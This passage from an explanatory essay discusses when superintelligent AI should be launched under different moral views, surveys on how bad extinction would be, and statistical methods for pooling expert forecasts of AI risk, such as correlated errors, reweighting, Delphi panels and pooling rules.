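or zero if this comes out negative. Waiting a year makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die before it can save them. When the first effect no longer outweighs the second, it is time to launch.

Suppose p is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula gives 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. The table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

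| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
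| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't improve at all, waiting achieves nothing. The result in the top row is hard to accept. Launching immediately comes out best there, even with an 80% chance of killing everyone, because a 20% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 280 years on average, seven times the 40 that people would otherwise have.

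Counting future lives greatly changes when someone should favour launching AI. As a rough comparison, suppose the risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year (an invented figure). Someone who only wants humanity to survive should wait until another year of safety work adds less to the chance of survival than those other dangers take away. That happens after roughly 38 years, when the AI risk reaches about 0.9%. Someone who doesn't count future lives should launch almost three decades earlier, at a risk about 20 times higher, even if the two agree on the facts and are equally bold.

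An impatient temperament could favour either an earlier or a later launch. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the distant centuries are worth less to them and the best launch date usually moves later. At a 50% risk with no safety progress, this discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now.

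The answer also depends on how much an extra year is worth to each person. Some people think a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. Bostrom rejects this idea, partly because people now associate old age with illness, but acknowledges that accepting it would make the best delay significantly longer. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off would generally shorten the delay.

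Bostrom presents his analysis as partial. He originally planned to cover future generations too, but says he may never get round to it. In a LessWrong comment, someone who appears to be Bostrom says they would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Critics have still read the paper as a case for acceleration. One of them, Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Older people like him have reason to favour speed only if they think the launch is likely enough to go well.

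### If AI minds count as successors

"Astronomical Waste" treats existential catastrophe as the loss of nearly all future value. That follows from human extinction if an asteroid kills everyone, but perhaps not if AIs survive and build a civilisation of their own. Let v be the value of the future those AIs would create, as a share of the value of the future that humans would otherwise have. Preventing the takeover then saves only 1 − v, and the longest worthwhile delay becomes Δp × (1 − v) × L. With a billion-year future and a delay that lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point, the results are:

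| Value of the AIs' future (v) | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as the human future would be good) | 20 million years |
| 0 (the AIs feel nothing) | 10 million years |
| 0.9 | 1 million years |
| 0.99999 | 100 years |
| 1 or more | None |

A total utilitarian should therefore want to slow down unless v is extremely close to 1 or above it. Someone who gives even odds to AIs being unconscious (v = 0) and to their lives being as valuable as human ones (v = 1) has an expected v of 0.5 and should still accept a delay of up to five million years. Their expected v would reach 1 only if they also saw a substantial chance that AIs' lives would be much better than humans'. Hendrycks's third step supplies this premise, so his warning applies mainly to utilitarians who are optimistic about the inner lives of unaligned AIs.

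Some people come close to this position. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that under total utilitarianism such AIs aren't clearly bad in expectation, because the theory gives no weight to whether they share human preferences. A key question in the post is how likely they are to be conscious or to create other conscious beings. Someone who thinks v is about 1 but still wants a pause must have other reasons, such as concern for people alive today or attachment to the human species.

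This disagreement can also affect how people report risks. Bostrom's former research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. Someone using these definitions could give a low estimate of existential risk while expecting AIs to replace humanity. In a survey that didn't define its terms, this person would seem unworried.

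### How bad do people think extinction would be?

The three positions differ mainly over what extinction would destroy. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied public views on this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. If the main harm is the deaths, the first difference is greater, because it involves 80% of the population instead of 20%. The second is greater if the main harm is the loss of humanity's future, which would make extinction "uniquely bad".

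The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions. One replaced humans with zebras, another made people sterile instead of killing them, and a third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would still reach after recovering from the smaller catastrophe. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

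| Version | 1,251 British adults | 855 American adults | 196 Oxford students | 71 people who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term future. Adding a few sentences about the future raised the British figure by 53 points. Participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so their temperaments should have been much the same in each and are unlikely to explain the rise. Leaving out the people who ranked the outcomes differently can't explain much of it either, because the figure still rises from 19% to 67% when everyone who saw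 each version is counted.

In these experiments, the prospect of a very good future made extinction seem worse, which is a reason for care, whereas accelerationists describe such a future as a reason to hurry. The experiments don't test the idea of AI successors, because participants who read about the very good future were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which might not be true if AIs carried on.

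The last column can't show whether the judgment leads people to work on existential risk or the other way round. The researchers recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups devoted to reducing that risk, and many had probably come across Parfit's argument before.

An earlier study of 183 Americans by the same team did find a link with disposition. More optimistic people thought extinction would be worse (r = 0.32), as did people who expected a better future (r = 0.51). An optimist may therefore think an AI catastrophe less likely but a greater loss, which would push their views on AI policy in opposite directions. The same participants were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 out of 7. Total utilitarians believe it does, while people who count only those already alive see no reason to create extra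 lives.

### What the Oxford scale could predict

Nobody seems to have published a study that relates scores on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to support for pausing or accelerating AI. Schubert and colleagues gave participants the scale but asked about extinction in general, not about AI policy.

In the closest study, *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether companies should develop ten kinds of AI for everyday use, such as an AI lawyer or a nutrition planner, and why. None of the ten involved a risk of extinction. A language model sorted the participants' explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, which is roughly utilitarian, and appeals to rules, such as the belief that children need a human teacher. About 83% of those asked wanted AI for IT support, and 91% of the explanations for that case used cost-benefit reasoning. Only 38% wanted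 an AI primary school teacher, the case with the most appeals to rules (30% of explanations). Cost-benefit reasoning may make people more open to AI, but people who already dislike the idea of an AI teacher may also cite a rule to explain why.

The Oxford scale might predict views on AI speed poorly because of how its items are worded. Kahane and colleagues' impartial beneficence item on equal concern covers "all human beings on the planet", so someone could agree completely and still give no weight to future generations or AIs. Another item states that failing to help someone is as wrong as harming them. Someone who agrees with it should take the 170,000 deaths that happen every day as seriously as deaths an AI might cause, which could make delaying AI look worse.

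*Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* lists all the instrumental harm items. One is about accepting innocent deaths as collateral damage "if more people are saved overall". Someone who agrees could support a risky AI launch for the sake of cures, or a pause during which some patients die waiting for them. Another item is about accepting temporary political oppression for the general good. People who agree with it might favour imposing a strict global ban on AI, or overriding a public vote to keep humans in control, which is what Hendrycks fears.

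| Argument | Whose welfare counts | Policy | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Astronomical Waste" | Everyone who could ever live | Whatever lowers existential risk, often delay | Equal concern, extended to future people | Accepting that some people alive today miss out on cures |
| Bostrom's 2026 models | People alive today | Launch soon or after a fairly short wait, in most cases | Treating failure to save people as seriously as killing them | Accepting a chance of killing everyone |
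| AI successors | All sentient beings, including AIs | Speed, if AIs' lives would be good enough | Equal concern, extended to AIs | Accepting human extinction |

Each subscale of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale could lead people to favour either a pause or faster development, so a correlation near zero between scores on the scale and support for a pause wouldn't show that moral views are irrelevant. Researchers would learn more by also asking how much weight people give to future generations and to sentient AIs, and how they think a pause would affect the risk from AI.

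## How should expert judgments be combined if temperament shapes them?

People with different moral outlooks may want different AI policies even when they agree about the danger, but they all need an estimate of how great the danger is. Governments and foundations usually ask several experts for a probability and combine the answers into one, which researchers call pooling. Pooling cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but a panel of people with similar temperaments could all be wrong in the same direction, and pooling can't correct that.

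### What a panel of similar people is worth

Suppose that experts' estimates miss the truth by errors that vary around zero with variance v. If n experts make independent errors, some aim too high and others too low, and the average of their estimates has an error variance of only v/n. If every pair of errors correlates at c, the variance of the average is

v × (c + (1 − c)/n)

If each expert's error has variance v and any two experts' errors have correlation c, the sum of n errors has variance n × v + n × (n − 1) × c × v. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error, v × (c + (1 − c)/n). As the panel grows, (1 − c)/n shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same.

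A trait that correlates at 0.2 with experts' errors explains 4% of the variance in those errors. If all 100 members of a panel have the same level of the trait, and their errors have no other common cause, the correlation between their errors (c) is 0.04. If each expert's error has variance v, the variance of the panel's average is v × (0.04 + 0.96/100), or about 0.05v, the same as for 20 independent experts. The table shows the equivalent number of independent experts at different correlations.

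| Correlation between errors (c) | Panel of 10 | Panel of 100 | Unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.04 | 7.4 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed in general that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Dependence also affects majority votes on yes-or-no questions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that these votes work well if each voter is right more often than chance and their errors aren't highly correlated.

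Temperament reduces the panel from 100 experts to the equivalent of 20 only if the experts have nothing else in common. Real experts also share textbooks, colleagues and favourite arguments. If those influences alone produced a correlation of 0.3, the panel of 100 would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent experts. Adding 0.04 for a shared trait would reduce that to 2.9. The 0.3 is invented, but the example shows that temperament does the most damage to panels that are otherwise very diverse.

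If a panel's members share a trait that affects their forecasts, averaging the forecasts doesn't remove its effect. In the earlier illustration, where forecasts had a standard deviation of 2 log-odds, people one standard deviation above average on such a trait gave forecasts 0.4 log-odds higher. If everyone on the panel is like that, the panel's average is also 0.4 log-odds too high, assuming the trait only distorts judgment. The members may still disagree strongly with one another, so disagreement within a panel is not evidence that it lacks a shared bias.

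Averaging expert judgments still makes more sense than trusting one impressive person when the experts' errors are correlated. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) compared weighted averages with individual judges and found that an average is almost always the better choice, even if the judges are biased. The exception is when someone can reliably identify the best judge in advance.

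### Recruiting people who make different mistakes

According to Davis-Stober and colleagues, the best person to add to a panel is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's. Negatively correlated errors are even better than independent ones, because when one person overestimates, another tends to underestimate. A less skilled judge who thinks differently can therefore be worth adding.

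Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, tested something similar by changing how people thought. They asked 152 people to date 40 historical events. One randomly chosen group had seven seconds per question and instructions to rely on intuition. Another had unlimited time and instructions to reason carefully, and a control group had unlimited time and no instructions on how to think. They then averaged the answers within randomly assembled crowds of 48.

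| Crowd | Average correlation between two members' errors | Average error of a crowd of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning only | 0.18 | 88 years |
| Intuition only | 0.07 | 82 years |
| No instructions | 0.16 | 79 years |
| Half careful, half intuitive | -0.03 (between one of each) | 52 years |

Individuals in every group were off by about 190 years on average, so the mixed crowd did better without having more accurate members. Mixed crowds also did best in two other experiments, one on football forecasts and one on guessing people's weight from photographs.

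The formula explains some of these results. It predicts that the crowd's typical error will be an individual's typical error multiplied by the square root of c + (1 − c)/n. For the group without instructions, this gives a crowd error of 78 years, almost exactly the actual figure. For the intuitive group it gives 61 years, but the crowd was off by 82. This may be because Keck and Tang's correlation measures how two people's errors rise and fall together from question to question, so it leaves out any constant bias, such as dating every event too late. A shared temperament could produce such a bias even if the correlation between errors were low.

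Keck and Tang told people how to think, which is different from recruiting people who habitually think that way. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* discusses the "diversity prediction theorem", an identity stating that, for any group, the squared error of the average judgment equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their judgments. Adding diversity can therefore make the average less accurate, if it raises the members' average squared error by more than it raises the variance.

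| Panel | Members' errors | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar people | +3 and +1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Different people, equally skilled | +3 and -1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Different people, one much less skilled | +3 and -7 | 29 | 25 | 4 |

The third panel is by far the most diverse, but its average is no better than the first panel's. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that the theorem therefore can't show that diversity helps in practice. In that paper's model of how people make estimates, diversity doesn't help at all.

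For AI risk, an organiser would need to know which trait affects people's errors, which existing studies don't establish, and find well-informed people at both ends of that trait. If nearly all alignment researchers are high in openness, the few who aren't may be unusual in other ways, and looking outside the field means recruiting people who know less about it. Recruiting from different professions and social circles seems more promising. It would probably bring in some variety of temperament, and it would reduce the influence of shared teachers and colleagues, which may matter more than temperament.

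### Reweighting and adjusting the answers

An organiser who can't change a panel's membership can still weight its members' answers. Suppose 80 of 100 panelists are high in some trait and 20 are low, while the target population is evenly split. Weighting each high scorer by 0.625 and each low scorer by 2.5 makes each group count as 50 people. If the high scorers average -2 in log-odds and the low scorers -3, this weighting lowers the pooled probability from 10.0% to 7.6%.

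Reweighting makes the panel's estimate less precise. A standard formula in survey research divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 64 here. This means the reweighted panel is only as precise as an equally weighted panel of 64, even if the panelists' errors are otherwise independent. If only two panelists were low scorers, each would need a weight of 25, and the result would depend heavily on those two people.

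Choosing the target population is harder. Reweighting a survey of voters makes sense because the aim is to find out what voters think. The aim of estimating extinction risk is to be accurate, and there is no reason to assume that people with the public's average level of anxiety or curiosity make the most accurate estimates. The same problem arose with the average philosopher's interest in numbers. Reweighting by trait also can't correct a bias that both groups share.

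Statistical adjustment removes the estimated effect of a trait from each forecast. If forecasts rise by 0.4 log-odds for each standard deviation of the trait, an analyst subtracts 0.4 from the forecast of anyone who is one standard deviation above average, so a forecast of 20% becomes about 14%. This works even if everyone on the panel scores high, as long as someone has estimated the effect in a more varied group.

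The adjustment may remove insight along with bias. The studies of personality and AI measured how traits relate to opinions, and nobody knows how those opinions relate to the true risk. Suppose people high in the trait give estimates 0.4 log-odds higher than average:

- If the whole difference is distortion, subtracting 0.4 removes the error.
- If the whole difference is insight, the original estimate was right and subtracting 0.4 makes it too low.
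- If half is distortion and half is insight, the original estimate is 0.2 too high and the adjusted one is 0.2 too low, so the adjustment achieves nothing.

Adjustment therefore helps only if distortion accounts for more than half of the trait's effect. Finding out whether it does takes the kind of independent evidence of error that Vavova's principle requires.

Small samples also make it hard to know how much to adjust. With 125 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 and the same spread of forecasts, the right amount to subtract could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 log-odds. Experts who knew about the adjustment could also change their answers to the personality questions to protect their forecasts. For now, adjusted estimates are more useful for checking how much temperament could matter than for replacing the original estimates.

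### Weighting by track record

An organiser could ignore temperament and give more weight to people who have been right before. The organiser wouldn't need to know which traits distort judgment, because any trait that makes people inaccurate should show up in their results.

The 2022 persuasion tournament is the best available test. The first accuracy results, published in 2025, cover the 38 of its 172 questions whose outcomes were known by then, on topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

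Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
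| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results may not be a good reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters about AI, because domain experts also expected faster progress in climate technology and were further from the truth there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

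The climate and AI experts were different people, so this doesn't reveal a trait in any individual, but it does show how a general tendency to expect fast change could make forecasts more accurate on one topic and less accurate on another. Someone's average score across topics could then look ordinary even if the tendency strongly affected each forecast.

The four AI outcomes also provide less evidence than four independent outcomes would, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If the errors on the four questions correlate at 0.6, which is a guess, the questions are worth about 1.4 independent ones by the same formula used for panels.

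The median forecast of the tournament's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Individuals didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median showed weak signs of beating the first rule but didn't beat the second. Its advantage over individuals shows that their errors weren't completely shared, but it is little evidence of whether they had a lean in common, because a common lean would have carried over into the median.

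Forecasters' short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Giving accurate forecasters more weight would therefore hardly change the pooled estimate of extinction risk. A score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which can hide a real correlation, so the next batch of questions, due to resolve in 2030, may reveal a link. Even if they do, skill at forecasting benchmarks might not carry over to events with no precedent.

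The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to find out which members of its current panel forecast AI progress most accurately and see what they believe about other topics. This could help with near-term questions about AI, where the panel will have many outcomes to learn from.

### Letting experts see one another's reasons

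Discussion may correct errors before anyone averages the answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to dominate.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts between September and November 2025. For each of 24 types of risk, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. In later rounds, they saw other experts' comments and charts of the group's answers, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

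The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. For dangerous AI capabilities, it was 21.5%. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction risk.

A Delphi study can't correct for who takes part. Some of these experts nominated themselves through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be more worried than experts in general. Asking people only about their own specialities may also have raised the estimates. If anxious people are more likely to volunteer or to specialise in a danger, all three rounds would have the same bias.

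The experts still disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, and suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step. That may not resolve them either, since an earlier adversarial collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters barely narrowed their gap. But exposing disagreements is useful because it can help distinguish misunderstood definitions, which are easy to fix, from different views of machine goals, which are harder to resolve.

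Discussion can also make a panel's average less accurate even when it improves the members' own estimates. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw others' estimates gave more correlated answers, and the group's accuracy could suffer. If 100 experts start with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, their average has an error variance of 0.109. If discussion then lowers each expert's variance to 0.8 but raises the correlation to 0.2, the variance of the average rises to 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8/100), or 0.166, even though the experts now agree more.

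With other numbers, discussion would help. Organisers can guard against cases where it makes the result worse by publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones. They could also ask panelists to share evidence before probabilities. Temperament may also matter during discussion, since agreeable people might move towards the group more readily than others. That is conjecture, but organisers could easily test it by including a personality questionnaire in the first round.

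### Why the pooling rule matters

The skeptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration finished with a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe, and the concerned ones with 20%. The most obvious way to pool these figures is to average them, which gives about 10%.

Another method averages the forecasts in log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.0012 for the skeptics and 0.25 for the concerned group. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%, which is about a sixth of the arithmetic mean.

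*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the second method, also called logarithmic pooling, as one that takes experts seriously when they give low probabilities. If the skeptics' forecast dropped from 0.12% to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.7% to about 0.002%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a milder example, in which forecasts of 0.1% and 50% pool to about 3%.

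In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each rule gives the correct answer. The table applies their conditions to the two medians.

| Rule | Pooled probability | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | Each forecast is right for a different possible case, and the two cases are equally likely |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | Both forecasts draw on the same evidence |
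| Multiplying the odds, starting from 50% | 0.03% | The forecasters began at 50% and then saw independent evidence |
| Multiplying the odds, starting from 1% | 2.9% | The forecasters began at 1% and then saw independent evidence |

The last two rows don't fit this dispute, because the forecasters had read many of the same arguments and started from different ideas of what normally happens. The choice between the first two depends on why people disagree. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one group has the right account of how AI systems will behave and nobody knows which group it is. Someone who gives each account a 50% chance of being right should put the probability of catastrophe at about 10%.

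If both groups see the same evidence and temperament pushes their log-odds equally far in opposite directions, averaging the log-odds cancels the distortion exactly, while taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities does not. But the groups are 5.3 log-odds apart, and the illustrative trait accounted for only 0.4 of that. Most of the gap seems to come from different views of what AI will do, which is a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean here, or at least to report both averages.

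The rules also differ in whose temperament affects the result. The arithmetic mean responds strongly to a lean among the most worried panelists and hardly at all to one among the least worried, while the geometric mean responds to both. Suppose an analyst lowers the concerned group's forecast by 0.4 log-odds, from 20% to 14%. The arithmetic mean falls from 10.1% to 7.2%, and the geometric mean from 1.7% to 1.4%. If the analyst raises the skeptics' forecast by the same amount, from 0.12% to 0.18%, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean rises from 1.7% to 2.1%.

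The tournament's organisers used medians, which work well when opinions form a single cluster but can shift sharply when they form two. If a panel of 101 has 51 skeptics who say 0.12% and 50 people who say 20%, the median is 0.12%. Inviting one more person from the second group in place of a skeptic would raise it to 20%.

Forecasting researchers often "extremize" by multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1. Tammet and colleagues note that this has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. The usual justification is that each forecaster holds different evidence, so the group should be more confident than its members. A multiplier of 1.5 would turn the 1.7% into 0.23%. If the panelists share their evidence and their temperament, extremizing makes the combined forecast more confident for no good reason.

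A single pooled figure also doesn't show how uncertain the panelists are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecast each made up about half of the total variation. Reporting only a typical expert's uncertainty therefore leaves out about half the variance, and the full range should be about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as wide as that expert's range.

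The choice of pooling rule affects a decision only when the level of risk people will accept falls between the estimates the rules produce. With pooled estimates of a 10% and a 1.7% chance of catastrophe, a government that would accept a 15% risk would go ahead under either, and one that would accept only 1% would stop under either. A government with a limit of 5% would stop if the estimate were 10% and go ahead if it were 1.7%.

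### Who should set the limit

Experts could supply the probabilities and leave a wider public to decide what those probabilities justify. Some evidence supports relying on experts for the probabilities. In the tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. No comparable evidence shows that AI researchers are better than the public at judging how much a cure for cancer is worth or how much risk to accept for it.

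In the toy calculation about fast development, the highest acceptable added risk is the benefit divided by the loss. Suppose experts agree that fast development adds 2 percentage points of risk. If they think the loss would be 40 times the benefit, their limit is 2.5 points and they will recommend going ahead. If the public thinks the loss would be 80 times the benefit, its limit is 1.25 points and it should want to slow down. A panel asked only for a recommendation would have replaced the public's values with its own, perhaps without noticing.

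Many survey questions mix predictions with values. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with only 42% of the public. Experts also expected AI to help more with problem-solving than the public did, but about two thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. The public may expect fewer benefits or care more about relationships, and a question about overall impact can't distinguish these explanations.

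Once probabilities and values are separated, organisers should also handle temperament differently in each. Two people who give different probabilities for the same event can't both be exactly right, so it makes sense to look for errors. But if they differ in how much risk they will accept, neither need be mistaken. A democratic decision should take a cautious person's caution into account rather than adjust it away. Organisers can reweight value judgments to represent the people who will live with the decision, whereas for probabilities there was no obvious population to represent.

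Critics of the proposal can point out that values enter before anyone gives a probability, because someone has to decide which outcomes to ask about and how to define them. The scale in the Delphi study put a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and lasting authoritarian rule in the same top category, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. An expert's "probability of catastrophe" on that scale therefore depends on a judgment about what counts as catastrophic. The experts also disagreed about who should be responsible for preventing harm, which Saeri and colleagues regard as largely a dispute about values. Organisers could let the public help choose the outcomes, and ask experts about deaths, losses and political changes separately.

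Splitting the questions may not keep values out of the answers, either. An expert who dreads extinction may report 10% instead of 5% for fear that a lower number will lead to complacency, and one who longs for cures may understate the risk. Payments for accuracy can't easily discourage this when the outcome is decades away. Organisers could also ask experts how much they value each outcome, leave those answers out of the decision, and check whether people who would mind a catastrophe more also think it more likely. A correlation would be a reason to examine the probabilities more closely, though it wouldn't prove that values had distorted them, since beliefs about AI could affect both.

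The public's answers have problems too, partly because whoever writes the background material can influence the values people express. In Schubert and colleagues' experiments, a few sentences about a very good future greatly raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. People would also need time, opposing arguments and concrete examples before choosing between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk, and a short opinion poll provides none of these.

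Even a well-informed national sample would leave out people in other countries, who would face the same catastrophe, and future generations, who would bear nearly all of the loss according to "Astronomical Waste". Organisers can invite people from other countries, but they can't recruit or reweight people who don't exist yet, so someone alive today has to decide how much future people's interests count. That decision could change the acceptable risk more than any choice of pooling rule.
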